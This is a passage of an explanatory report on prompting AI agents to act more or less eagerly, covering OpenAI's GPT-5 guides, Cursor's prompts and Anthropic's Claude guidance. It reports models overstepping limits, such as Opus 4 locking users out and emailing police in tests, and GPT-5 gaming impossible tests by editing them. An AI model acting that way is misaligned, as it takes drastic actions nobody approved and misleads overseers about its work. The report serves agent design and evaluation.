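General encouragement to act can also take effect in situations the operator didn't anticipate. The Anthropic system card describes tests in which Opus 4 had access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and a system prompt with a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions where the context might look ethically questionable. The October guide doesn't repeat this warning, although the `default_to_action` block is unlikely to have the same effect because it is much milder and directs Claude towards what the user probably wants.

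Operators can edit these sample blocks, and `default_to_action` may be safe enough unedited in a product where users review every change before it takes effect. An operator in 2025 could have kept the block for ordinary edits and added that Claude must ask before deleting files, sending messages or spending money. For the actions that could do the most harm, having the harness hold the tool call until the user approved it would have been safer still, since that works even when the model misjudges the request. Anthropic later published a prompt that sorts actions by whether they can be undone.

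## OpenAI's GPT-5 guide: effort, stopping rules, tool budgets and escape hatches

OpenAI's April guide dealt mainly with agents that do too little, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, could also do too much. It gathers context thoroughly before it acts, which helps with a hard-to-find bug but wastes time and money on a customer's question about opening hours. OpenAI therefore explains first how to reduce the model's eagerness, then how to increase it.

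GPT-5 can be thorough without making more tool calls than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports that it made 45% fewer tool calls than o3 at high reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified, and scored 74.9% to o3's 69.1%. On easy requests, though, GPT-5 may keep exploring after it has enough information.

GPT-5 can also be too hesitant. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide*, published after the release, lists "overly deferential" among the common problems, although OpenAI had said at launch that the model was more proactive than earlier ones at finishing ambitious tasks without waiting for a go-ahead. An agent can both investigate too much and defer too much, for example by reading thirty files and then asking whether it may edit one. Operators therefore need separate controls for how much an agent investigates and how readily it proceeds without asking.

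### Lower reasoning effort

The simplest control is the `reasoning_effort` setting. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models offered low, medium and high, and GPT-5 added "minimal". OpenAI says a lower level makes the model explore less deeply and finish sooner, and many jobs give consistent results at medium or even low.

The effort setting affects both how much an agent thinks and how willingly it calls tools. An operator who wants an agent to read only two files but think hard about them therefore has to keep the effort high and limit the reading in the prompt. The setting also applies to every tool in a request, so it can't make an agent more willing to search but less willing to make payments.

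OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly effort affects tool calls, and the effect seems to depend on the task. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, ran two versions of the later GPT-5.6 a total of 840 times on 14 office jobs, such as coding invoices and reviewing access rights. In one version, raising effort from low to the maximum increased median reasoning from 72 tokens to 408, but the median number of tool calls stayed at 16. In the other, the median rose from 16 to 17 calls. The agents worked through short queues under written rules, so the job largely determined the number of calls.

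Effort probably matters more when the agent decides how much to look at. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks with written limits on tool use. GPT-5.1 broke the limit on total tool calls significantly more often with thinking turned on, and the paper suggests that the extra deliberation led to more exploratory calls.

### Search rules with an early stop

Operators can also tell the agent when it has searched enough. OpenAI supplies a sample block for this, with the goal "Get enough context fast". The agent starts with broad searches, runs several at once, reads the top results of each and avoids repeating a query. It should then stop searching if it meets either of two conditions:

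- It can name the exact content to change.
- About 70% of the top results point to one area of the project.

If the results conflict or the task's scope is still unclear, the agent may run one more batch of searches and must then proceed. It should trace only the code it will modify or directly rely on, so that it doesn't follow references through the whole project. After that, it searches again only if its change fails a check or something new turns up.

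The first condition is more useful because an agent either can or can't write down the line it intends to change. The model has to estimate the 70% figure roughly, since no software calculates it. Results can also agree without pointing to the fault. If every query contains "login", most results will come from the login folder, even when the fault is somewhere else. OpenAI's instruction to vary the queries reduces this risk.

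Both conditions concern where to make a change, and an agent can meet them without knowing whether the change is right. In the login example, an agent that has read the test and the login code can either update the test to expect the dashboard or change the code to send people back to the home page. Because the two files disagree, the agent may run one more batch of searches, perhaps through the project's history. If the history doesn't show which edit is right, the agent must still proceed under OpenAI's block, so it has to guess.

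The later version in the troubleshooting guide is more specific about quantity, suggesting four to eight queries and three to five results from each, so even a search meant to be efficient can involve reading 40 results. Instead of the 70% rule, it lets the agent act once it can reproduce a failing test or is highly confident of where the bug is. This condition works well for a vague bug report, where reproducing the problem is much of the work, but badly for the login question, because the agent could meet it by running the failing test once, before reading any code.

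### A cap of two calls and a way out

OpenAI offers a shorter block with a tool budget for operators who want to be "maximally prescriptive". The agent should give a correct answer as quickly as possible, which usually means "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls".

On its own, a cap like this can leave the agent unable to follow all its instructions. Suppose the system prompt also says "Make sure your answer is correct." To answer the question about the login test, the agent uses one call on the test and one on the login code. It would need a third to search the project's history and learn whether the colleague meant to change the destination. That call would break the cap, but without it the agent can't be sure its answer is correct. The easiest way to appear to satisfy both rules is to present a guess as a finding, much as GPT-4.1 might invent a phone number when a rule requires a tool call.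 GPT-5 may also use up reasoning trying to reconcile the two instructions.

OpenAI's remedy is an escape hatch, a clause that allows the agent to fall short of an instruction it can't fully satisfy. In the sample block, the clause "even if it might not be fully correct" lowers the standard for the answer, so the agent can stop after two calls without breaking any rule.

The block contains another escape hatch, though OpenAI doesn't label it as one. If the agent thinks it needs more time, it should give the user its latest findings and open questions, and continue if the user agrees. This suits the login question well, because the agent can report that the test and the code disagree, and ask whether the dashboard was deliberate or whether it should look into the history.

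However, the clause about correctness permits an answer that may be wrong without requiring the agent to admit the doubt. The user may then be unable to tell a quick guess from a checked answer. An operator can fix this by adding a sentence such as "List anything you did not check."

The word "usually" weakens the cap's "absolute maximum", so a model could reasonably treat the number as a preference. The troubleshooting guide caps calls at two per request "unless new information makes more strictly necessary". Almost any search produces new information, so OpenAI in effect lets the model decide when the cap applies.

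### Do escape hatches work?

OpenAI reports no test of its escape hatches, but other researchers have tested the technique on coding agents. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. The researchers then let the agent end the run at once by submitting the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`. GPT-5's cheating fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly.

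The prompt behind the 54% result already told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. But the harness kept returning failed submissions for another attempt, so the agent had no way to stop. The large improvement came when the harness let it stop. This suggests that operators who include an escape hatch in a prompt should also give the agent a way to use it, such as a reply that ends the turn or a tool that passes the problem to a person.

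The escape hatch had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so operators can't assume that one that works with one vendor's model will work with another's. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises a broader test by Gomez, which covered eight models. Giving agents a structured way to report problems, a form of escape hatch, reduced cheating from 23.6% of runs to 15.0%. A written policy against cheating reduced it to 9.7%, and the two together reduced it to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

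OpenAI's clause about needing more time works only if the agent notices early enough that it needs more, which models do poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs by five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each model at every step how much more budget it would need to finish. Across four kinds of task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On runs that went on to fail, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and generally recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

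Stopping a run once the model declared the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, though it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Counting tool calls is easier for an agent than predicting failure, so an operator can instead use an instruction such as "After two tool calls, report what you have found and what is still open."

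### Budgets in the prompt and in the harness

A model can fail to follow a limit in its system prompt. In tests by Ye and colleagues, every model broke at least one written constraint in more than half of the tasks. Among the limits on resources, the models most often broke those on the number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, which teaches them to overlook such limits. The test prompts combined seven kinds of constraint on average and ran to more than 4,700 tokens, so models should follow a single cap in a short prompt more reliably, though they may still break it.

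The harness can enforce a limit because every tool runs through it. The vendors' interfaces also offer settings that resemble a budget, some of which are enforced more strictly than others.

| Form of budget | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the system prompt | Any tool the operator names | The model decides whether to stop |
| Anthropic's task budget | Tokens, including those in tool calls and results | Claude should finish, but may run over |
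| OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` setting | Calls to OpenAI's built-in tools, counted together | The API ignores further calls |
| A counter in the operator's harness | Any tool the harness runs | The harness refuses the call and can explain why |

OpenAI defines `max_tool_calls` as a limit on calls to built-in tools, such as web search. It doesn't cover the tools an operator has written, which are often the ones that spend money or delete data. The limit may also fail for built-in tools. In *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a response completed 18 web searches under a limit of 10, and suspects that the counter restarted when the API compressed a long conversation.

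Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a later compromise, supported on Claude Opus 4.7 and most newer models. Claude sees a running count of its remaining tokens and paces its work to finish within the budget. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, cuts off the output of any single request. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so the feature doesn't help with tasks as small as a two-call lookup.

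Showing the agent its remaining budget can help even when the harness enforces the limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and at most ten calls to each of two web tools. Without being told its budget, the model answered 10.3% correctly. When the harness reported the remaining calls after each step and gave advice on how to use them, the score rose to 12.8%, about the same as with a hundred calls per tool and neither the count nor the advice.

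However, at the same limit of ten, the agent made slightly more searches with the report than without it, and the average cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. An agent that can see its allowance may be more inclined to use it, especially if the prompt advises it to make the best use of its resources, as the prompt in this experiment did. Operators who care mainly about cost should therefore set a low limit rather than rely on the report.

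In *AgentLTL* (2026), when a harness blocked a call that broke a limit on the number or order of calls and sent a warning, the models repeated the same call less than 1.1% of the time. They often tried something else instead, and for two of the models the warnings added roughly six and ten tool calls. The wording of the refusal therefore matters, because "Limit reached" alone invites another attempt. Adding "Answer with what you have and say what you could not check" puts the escape hatch in the harness's message, so the agent sees it when it needs it.

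### Asking for more persistence

To make GPT-5 more eager, OpenAI recommends raising the reasoning effort and adding a persistence block to the prompt. The block begins with the GPT-4.1 reminder to keep going until the problem is solved and adds two instructions. The agent must never stop or hand the task back to the user when uncertain, but should "research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue". It also must not ask the user to confirm assumptions, but should act on the most reasonable one and document it for the user to read afterwards.

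This moves the user's check from before the work to after it. With the block, an agent asked about the login test might assume that the colleague added the dashboard on purpose, then update the test and note the assumption in its report. If the assumption is wrong, the user can see that from the note and reverse a small edit. The user may well prefer this to coming back from lunch to find a question waiting.

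OpenAI justifies not asking the user by saying that the agent "can always adjust later". Whether it can depends on the operator's product. An agent can reverse an edit to a file with a saved history, but not a payment or an email to four hundred customers. Documenting the assumption behind the email helps the user understand the mistake but doesn't undo it.

Like the GPT-4.1 reminder, the block has no escape hatch, even though OpenAI recommends one for agents with a short search budget. OpenAI adds that prompts should generally state the agent's stop conditions, separate safe from unsafe actions and define when, if ever, the agent may hand back to the user. The sample block doesn't cover unsafe actions or permitted handovers, so the operator has to write those instructions. OpenAI's short leaflet *GPT-5 for Coding* also advises developers to set a tool budget and specify when the agent should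 check in with the user, but its example contains only the instruction not to ask.

OpenAI varied its prompts by task in its own benchmark runs. For SWE-bench Verified, it told GPT-5 that it could make any number of tool calls because the user was "very patient". For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the prompt included the ban on asking for confirmation and a warning about a time limit. The prompt for a retail agent included the basic reminder to keep going but left out the ban. Before cancelling an order or otherwise changing the database, the agent had to describe the change and get an explicit yes. It could also transfer the customer to a person if a request was beyond its powers. These rules probably come from the benchmark's store policy, but the prompt shows how an operator can encourage persistence and still require permission.

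An agent can also announce its plan and continue without waiting for a reply. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such updates, called tool preambles, before and between its tool calls, and developers can adjust how often they appear. A user who reads "I'll update the test to expect the dashboard" has a chance to object. But an update offers no protection if nobody reads it, or if the agent finishes the action before the user can respond.

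### Minimal effort and the return of the GPT-4.1 reminders

At minimal effort, GPT-5 produces few or no reasoning tokens. OpenAI recommends this setting to developers who need fast replies and to those moving from GPT-4.1. With so little private reasoning, GPT-5 has much the same weakness as GPT-4.1, so OpenAI brings back similar reminders. It calls persistence reminders and unambiguous tool instructions "particularly critical" at this level, and recommends prompting the model to plan in its visible text. It also warns that performance varies more with the wording of the prompt than at higher levels.

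One line of the guide's sample prompt tells the agent to finish only when the user has confirmed that they're done. That makes sense in a customer-service conversation, but an agent that runs overnight has no user to confirm this, so the operator should replace the line with a condition the agent can check for itself.

OpenAI's guidance is inconsistent about whether to use minimal effort for agents. Its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends minimal effort for light tasks, such as classifying or reformatting text, and advises against it for work that involves many tools or several planned steps. Yet the prompting guide explains how to run agents at this level and includes the retail prompt written for it. An operator could start at low effort and drop to minimal, with the reminders in place, only if the agent is too slow. In GPT-5.1, OpenAI replaced minimal with "none", according to its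 list of the model's settings.

### A different threshold for each tool

Reasoning effort and the persistence block apply to everything the agent does. OpenAI also advises developers to decide, for each tool, how uncertain the agent must be before it asks the user. The threshold should be much lower for making a payment or deleting a file than for searching. OpenAI gives no numbers or sample wording for these thresholds.

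A simple calculation shows why the thresholds should be so far apart. The calculation is this report's, not OpenAI's, and the amounts are invented. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to do the wrong thing, L the loss if it does, and a the loss from asking, mainly the user's time. The expected loss is p × L if the agent goes ahead without asking, and a if it asks and the answer removes the doubt. The agent should therefore ask when p × L > a, or equivalently when p > a/L.

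Suppose a question costs the user $0.50 and a wrong order costs $40 to put right. The agent should then ask whenever its doubt exceeds a threshold of 0.50/40, or 1.25%. Over a hundred orders with 5% doubt each, never asking would lead to about five wrong orders and cost $200, while asking every time would cost $50. At 1% doubt, never asking would cost $40, which is less than the $50 for asking. For a search that wastes one cent if it goes wrong, the threshold is 5,000%. Doubt can't exceed 100%, so the agent should never ask.

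| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask when doubt exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Run a search | $0.01 | Never ask |
| Edit a file with a saved history | $2 | 25% |
| Pay for an order | $40 | 1.25% |
| Delete a file with no backup | $500 | 0.1% |

Asking might also cost $20 instead of $0.50 if the user is asleep and a question would hold up the work for eight hours. The agent should then ask before paying only if its doubt is above 50%, and it should edit a file without asking, however doubtful it is. This situation is the strongest argument for OpenAI's instruction to assume, proceed and document, at least where the work is easy to reverse. Even overnight, the agent should ask before deleting the file if its doubt is above 4%.

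In practice, p is hard to estimate. A model can't reliably tell a 1% doubt from a 2% doubt, so an instruction to ask above 1.25% would be of little use. For payments and deletions, where the threshold is close to zero, the operator might as well require confirmation every time and have the harness hold the call until the user agrees. For searches, the operator can forbid questions. The agent's judgement matters most for actions in between, such as ordinary edits, where describing when to ask works better than setting a percentage. For example, the prompt could tell the agent to ask if two reasonable readings of the request would lead it to change different files.

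### What OpenAI measured

The guide's one before-and-after figure, the gain of 4.3 percentage points on Tau-Bench Retail, came from preserving the model's reasoning between tool calls, not from any of these controls. Without that reasoning, GPT-5 has to work out its plan again after each call. OpenAI calls the improvement statistically significant but doesn't give the number of runs. The gain is also small, at most seven tasks, since Ye and colleagues count 165 tasks in all of Tau-Bench and the retail tasks are only part of it.

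The change may still affect eagerness indirectly. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide lists the loss of earlier reasoning as a frequent cause of excessive tool calls, because the model no longer has its reasons for choosing a tool. Before adding a tool budget, an operator whose agent keeps repeating searches should check that the harness passes earlier reasoning back to the model. OpenAI gives only the scores for each condition, though tool call counts could have supported this explanation.

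A note in the launch post describes something closer to a test of an eagerness prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly. It says the same prompt did not help o3, which implies that it helped GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't report by how much.

OpenAI published no scores for its eagerness prompts, so operators have to measure the effects themselves. The troubleshooting guide suggests tracking the number of tool calls per turn, repeated calls to the same tool within a couple of seconds, and the share of answers that needed no tools. These figures show whether the agent is using tools less, but operators also have to check whether its answers have become worse. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends running the existing prompts unchanged first, to get a baseline, and then changing one thing at a time. If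 an operator lowers the reasoning effort and adds a two-call cap at once, they won't know which change caused a drop in quality.

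## GPT-5 with old and contradictory prompts

GPT-5 can perform worse when its prompt contains instructions that were exaggerated to push a less thorough model, or instructions that contradict each other. OpenAI illustrates the exaggeration with the system prompt of Cursor, the code-editor company that tested GPT-5 before release, and the contradictions with a made-up prompt for a clinic.

### Cursor's order to be thorough

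Cursor's system prompt contained a block called `maximize_context_understanding`. It told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information", to have the "FULL picture" before replying, and to make extra tool calls or ask clarifying questions as needed. According to OpenAI, older models needed this instruction, but GPT-5 doesn't. On small tasks, the block often made GPT-5 search repeatedly when it already had enough information to answer.

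Cursor renamed the block to `context_understanding` and softened the wording. Under the new version, the agent should gather more information if it isn't confident in an edit that may only partly meet the request. It should also lean towards finding answers itself rather than asking the user.

The new wording lets the agent stop researching once it is confident in its edit, whereas an agent told to get the full picture before replying can always find another file to read. The old block also invited clarifying questions, which the new one discourages. OpenAI says GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search and when to rely on what it knew, while remaining just as autonomous. Cursor changed the block's name and text together, so it's unclear whether removing "maximize" from the name made any difference.

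Cursor may have only partly softened the prompt. *Cursor GPT-5 System Prompt* is an unofficial copy, dated 22 October 2025, posted by the GitHub user adiasg. Its renamed block still labels repeated searches "MANDATORY" and tells the agent to keep searching until it is confident that nothing important remains. If the copy is accurate, Cursor either kept much of the old pressure to search or later restored it.

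OpenAI generalized from Cursor's experience, warning in its coding leaflet that such firm language can backfire. Anthropic later gave similar advice about emphatic wording.

### Telling the agent that users can reject its edits

Cursor also found that GPT-5 sometimes interrupted longer tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. In response, Cursor added details about its product to the prompt, including the features that let users undo or reject changes. According to the new passage, users see the agent's edits as proposals, so the edits "can be quite proactive, as the user can always reject". If the next step is a code change, the agent should make the change and then ask whether the user accepts it.

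A model can't decide sensibly whether to ask without some idea of what a mistake would cost, and the editor's reject button isn't visible to it. In the earlier calculation, a question cost $0.50 and a wrong edit $2, so the agent should ask when its doubt exceeds 25%. If rejecting the edit costs the user only $0.60 in reading time (also an invented amount), the threshold rises to 83%.

Telling the model that users can reject its edits raises the threshold only for edits. Simply telling it to be proactive encourages payments and emails just as much as edits, and the model has to guess the exceptions.

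The passage also means that the agent should make its edits easy to read, with clear variable names, because a person will review each change. An agent asked about the login test could update the test to expect the dashboard and present that as a small proposed change, which the user could reject if the dashboard was a mistake.

Along with the facts, Cursor's passage tells the agent that it should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. OpenAI reports that the passage improved performance on longer tasks, but the improvement could have come from the facts, the instruction or both.

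The facts also have to cover everything the agent can do. Cursor's *GPT-5* page lists running terminal commands and controlling a browser among the model's tools. Rejecting an edit doesn't reverse a command that has already deleted a database. An operator who copied the passage into a product without a review step would give the agent false information about the risk.

### What Cursor measured

Cursor's launch post, *GPT-5 is now available in Cursor* (Sanger, 2025), collects impressions from five of the company's engineers, but it has no figures and doesn't mention either prompt change. One engineer had steered GPT-5 towards asking fewer follow-up questions. Another found that vague requests sent it in an unexpected direction. Cursor was hardly neutral, since its chief executive praised the model in OpenAI's launch announcement.

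Cursor can measure the effects of such changes. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company runs its own benchmark and also gives different versions of its harness to different users. It then compares measures such as the number of tool calls and the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after a set time. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI published a count of searches on small tasks before and after the rewording, which would have tested OpenAI's account directly.

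In a post about adapting its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, Cursor (2025) reports that removing earlier reasoning from GPT-5-Codex lowered its performance by 30% on Cursor's benchmark. The post compares this with a 3% loss that OpenAI had observed for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. These are the clearest numbers from Cursor, but they don't measure the effect of old or contradictory prompts.

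According to the post, Cursor had also told Codex to preserve tokens and not be wasteful, and the model sometimes abandoned ambitious tasks on the grounds that it wasn't supposed to waste tokens. Cursor explains that OpenAI's models give the system prompt precedence over the user's messages, so an operator's instruction to save tokens can override the user's request.

Cursor's changes evidently didn't solve the problem for everyone. In *GPT-5 paralyzed by excessive thinking?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes giving the agent about 30 failing tests and returning 15 minutes later to find that it had alternated between thinking and reading files without editing anything. Claude Sonnet 4 then fixed the tests in two or three minutes. This is one anecdote, but the user's version of Cursor was built about a week after GPT-5's launch.

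### The clinic prompt

OpenAI's clinic prompt is for CareFlow Assistant, a fictional agent that sorts patients by symptoms and books appointments. OpenAI calls the prompt an adversarial example, one that may look consistent at first but contains two conflicts.

| Instruction | Conflicting instruction | OpenAI's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never book without the patient's explicit consent recorded in the chart | In the two most urgent categories, book the earliest same-day slot as the first action, without contacting the patient | Book the slot after informing the patient |
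| Always look up the patient's profile before any other action | In high-urgency cases, tell the patient to call 911 immediately, before any scheduling | Skip the lookup in an emergency and give the 911 advice at once |

Suppose a patient reports severe chest pain, and the chart records no consent. Under the prompt's contradictory instructions, the agent must look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, give the emergency advice immediately, book an appointment as its first action, and not book an appointment.

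When two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the later one. GPT-5, according to OpenAI, uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. It probably does this because it follows instructions precisely, and a model that treats both instructions as binding has to look for an action that satisfies both.

In the clinic prompt, the model may even find a way to satisfy both rules. Another rule lets it hold a slot tentatively when it doesn't know whether the patient has consented, and then request confirmation. But the model has to work out whether a hold counts as booking. If the chart shows that the patient refused consent, no action satisfies both rules, and the extra reasoning only adds to the patient's wait and the operator's bill.

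The consent rules also conflict over how eager the agent should be, since one requires it to wait for the patient and the other requires it to act alone. Changing the reasoning effort wouldn't settle which rule the clinic wants.

OpenAI's fix for emergencies works well because it specifies when the agent should skip the lookup. Its fix for consent is weaker. OpenAI says the new wording is consistent with booking only with consent, but an agent can tell a patient about a booking without getting the patient's agreement or recording it in the chart. A safer instruction would tell the agent to hold the slot, ask the patient, record the answer and book only if the patient agrees.

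OpenAI says that removing the contradictions makes GPT-5's reasoning much more efficient, but it gives no token counts or response times. It also wrote the prompt to cause problems, so the example can't show how often ordinary prompts cause them.

### Contradictions outside the example

OpenAI says several early users found such contradictions when they reviewed their products' prompts, and that removing them greatly improved GPT-5's performance, though again it gives no figures. It attributes the contradictions to different people repeatedly updating the same prompt.

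*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) found the same kind of problem in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its 1,490-line prompt told the model to always use a to-do list tool, but the instructions for saving and submitting code told it never to use that tool. Mason counted four direct contradictions in the prompt. He analysed the text and didn't test how the contradictions affected the agent's work.

Operators may not learn about a contradiction from the agent's replies. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. Among the replies that followed one of the two instructions, at most 2.92% flagged or hedged the conflict, by the paper's keyword count. When both instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of such replies followed the first one. OpenAI reports the opposite for GPT-4.1. The tests included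 OpenAI's gpt-oss models but not GPT-5, so operators can't assume that either order is safe.

Models can often detect a conflict when asked to look for one. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models could identify conflicting constraints but usually answered without mentioning them. This supports OpenAI's suggestion to have a model review the prompt as a separate task before the agent acts on it.

OpenAI offers a prompt optimizer for this purpose and tested it in *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer*. GPT-5 wrote 30 scripts from a prompt with mild contradictions and 30 from an improved version. All 60 scripts gave exact results. With the improved prompt, average running time fell from 7.9 to 7.0 seconds, and peak memory use fell from 3,626 to 578 kilobytes.

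These figures describe the scripts, not GPT-5's reasoning time. The improved prompt also included a complete example solution, so the gains may have little to do with removing contradictions. OpenAI's forum announcement *Prompting GPT-5 is different* shortens the result to "Cut runtime by 1s", which readers could easily take to mean that the model answered faster.

### Symptoms and remedies in the troubleshooting guide

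OpenAI's troubleshooting guide lists contradictory instructions as one possible cause of overthinking, and also lists several other faults that affect an agent's initiative. OpenAI's startup team reports the same recurring faults from its work with hundreds of startups, but doesn't say how common each one is.

| Symptom | Cause given by OpenAI | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to easy requests take too long | Too much reasoning effort, no clear definition of "done", or conflicting guidance | Lower the effort; add a stop condition and one quick self-check |
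| The model answers after too little thought | None given | Raise the effort by one level; have the model score its draft against a short list of criteria |
| The agent defers to the user too much | None given | Add a persistence instruction, preferably with effort at low or above |
| Tool calls don't advance the answer | Overlapping tools, prompts that reward thoroughness, too much effort, or lost reasoning | Answer from existing context by default; give each tool one job and state when not to use it |
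| A tool call contains a long string of repeated garbage | A contradiction between sections of the prompt | Ask GPT-5 to find the fault in the prompt and tool definitions |

An agent that stops early may have thought too little or may be waiting for permission. If it names a likely cause for the login test's failure without opening the login code, the operator should try a higher effort level. If it has found the mismatch and asks whether it may edit the test, a persistence instruction is more likely to help.

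To reduce overthinking, OpenAI also supplies a "fast path" block that tells the model to answer simple questions immediately, without tools or status updates. If the model is unsure whether a question qualifies, it should ask one brief clarifying question. The login question doesn't qualify, because answering it requires looking at the project.

The persistence block in the same guide tells the agent not to ask the user to clarify assumptions. An operator who pastes both blocks into one prompt to fix other problems therefore adds a new contradiction. The fast path also tells the model to ignore all instructions after it, so rules about matters such as confidentiality need to come before it.

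OpenAI produced many of these additions by waiting until GPT-5 gave a good but slow answer, then asking it how to change its instructions so that it could answer faster next time. OpenAI recommends asking several times, looking for suggestions that recur, and testing each change, because some suggestions fit only the conversation that prompted them.

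## Anthropic's guidance for Claude 4.5 to 4.8

In October 2025, Anthropic was still explaining how to make Claude edit code instead of only suggesting edits. Much of its later agent advice for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is about restraining the models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 interpreted instructions more literally and called tools less often, so operators who had just removed instructions encouraging the model to act may have had to restore some of them.

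### Softening old instructions

To prevent needless tool calls by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic advises softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...". Cursor had made a similar change to its search instructions for GPT-5.

A checklist on skills.cat for moving prompts to Opus 4.5 applies the same idea to other emphatic wording, such as changing "ALWAYS do X" to "Do X". It recommends these edits only if users report needless tool calls, and only in instructions that trigger tools. Without the second restriction, a developer might also soften "NEVER delete customer records". The checklist's change from "You MUST" to "You should" needs care because it makes a requirement sound optional. For a mandatory step, a developer can instead write "Check the customer's identity before every refund", which is still an order without the emphatic wording.

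Some wording makes agents overuse tools even without emphasis. Anthropic warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" leads Opus 4.6 to make too many calls, and recommends removing such rules. An agent is nearly always in some doubt, so the rule nearly always applies. For example, "If in doubt, search the project's history" helps with the login test, where the history may show whether the colleague meant to add the dashboard, but it can also make the agent search the history before correcting a spelling mistake.

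Anthropic suggests replacing rules that make a tool the default with "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem". This is still rather broad, since almost any search adds something to an agent's understanding. A narrower rule, such as "Search the history when the test and the code disagree", gives the model a condition it can check.

Opus 4.6 also explores more than earlier models before it starts work, especially at higher effort, and may follow several lines of research that nobody requested. It tends to hand parts of a task to additional agents, called subagents, even when a single text search would be faster. In its sample text, Anthropic reserves subagents for work that can run in parallel or needs its own context, and tells Claude to make single-file edits itself.

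The skills.cat checklist describes the opposite fault in Opus 4.5, which could be too cautious about exploring code and propose fixes without reading the files. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. An operator who had corrected Opus 4.5 with a firm instruction to read every relevant file could easily have made Opus 4.6 worse by keeping that instruction.

### Limits on scope and limits on risk

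Anthropic offers a block of system-prompt text to discourage over-engineering. The text limits Claude to changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, so a bug fix doesn't justify tidying the code around it. Claude shouldn't add comments or other documentation to code it didn't change. It shouldn't write error handling for situations that can't occur, though it should still check data from users or outside services. It also shouldn't build helper functions for one-off operations or design for needs that may never arise.

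Another block covers risky actions. Anthropic warns that without guidance, Opus 4.6 might delete files, overwrite a project's shared history or post to outside services. The block encourages Claude to take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests. Claude should ask the user before taking actions that are destructive, are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. It also shouldn't use destructive actions as a shortcut past an obstacle, such as bypassing a safety check or discarding an unfamiliar file that may be someone's unfinished work.

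Suppose the user in the login example confirms that the dashboard is deliberate and writes, "Please fix the login test." While working, the agent finds untidy session code, a half-finished file that stops the tests from running, and an automatic check that blocks the agent from saving its changes to the project's history.

| Possible action | Under the over-engineering block | Under the reversibility block |
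|---|---|---|
| Make the test expect the dashboard, then run it | Allowed, because the user requested it | Allowed, because it is local and easy to undo |
| Tidy the session code | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Add error handling for a case that can't occur | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Delete the half-finished file | Unclear, because it might count as necessary | Ask first |
| Bypass the automatic check | Not mentioned | Forbidden as a shortcut |
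| Send the fix to the shared copy of the project | Not mentioned | Ask first |

Operators who worry about both unnecessary changes and actions that are hard to undo need both blocks. The reversibility block alone would allow an agent to rewrite the session code, because the user can undo every edit. If the agent had only the over-engineering block, it might delete the half-finished file to run the test.

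The reversibility block also helps when a user tells the agent to delete old branches without knowing what is in them, a case that `default_to_action` and its opposite don't settle. Anthropic lists deleting branches among the actions that warrant confirmation and makes no exception for deletions the user has requested, so, read strictly, the guidance requires Claude to ask even then. This will irritate users who know what they are deleting, but they can answer quickly if the agent lists the branches and when each was last changed.

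An operator who pastes in all of Anthropic's sample prompts can create a small contradiction. One prompt tells Claude to remove its temporary files at the end of the task, while the reversibility block lists deleting files among the actions that need confirmation. Exempting files that the agent created during the task would resolve this. The block also doesn't cover an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to confirm an action. The operator could tell it to skip the risky step, do whatever doesn't depend on it and report what it left undone.

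Anthropic gives no figures for how well either block works.

### From thinking budgets to effort

Before Opus 4.5, developers could use `budget_tokens` to cap the number of tokens Claude used for private reasoning. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic introduced an effort setting that affects everything the model writes, including its replies and tool calls. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the setting had three levels at launch. Anthropic added more levels in later models and phased out `budget_tokens`.

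| Model | Effort levels | Fixed thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | low, medium, high | Works alongside effort |
| Opus 4.6 | low, medium, high, max | Still works, but Anthropic has deprecated it |
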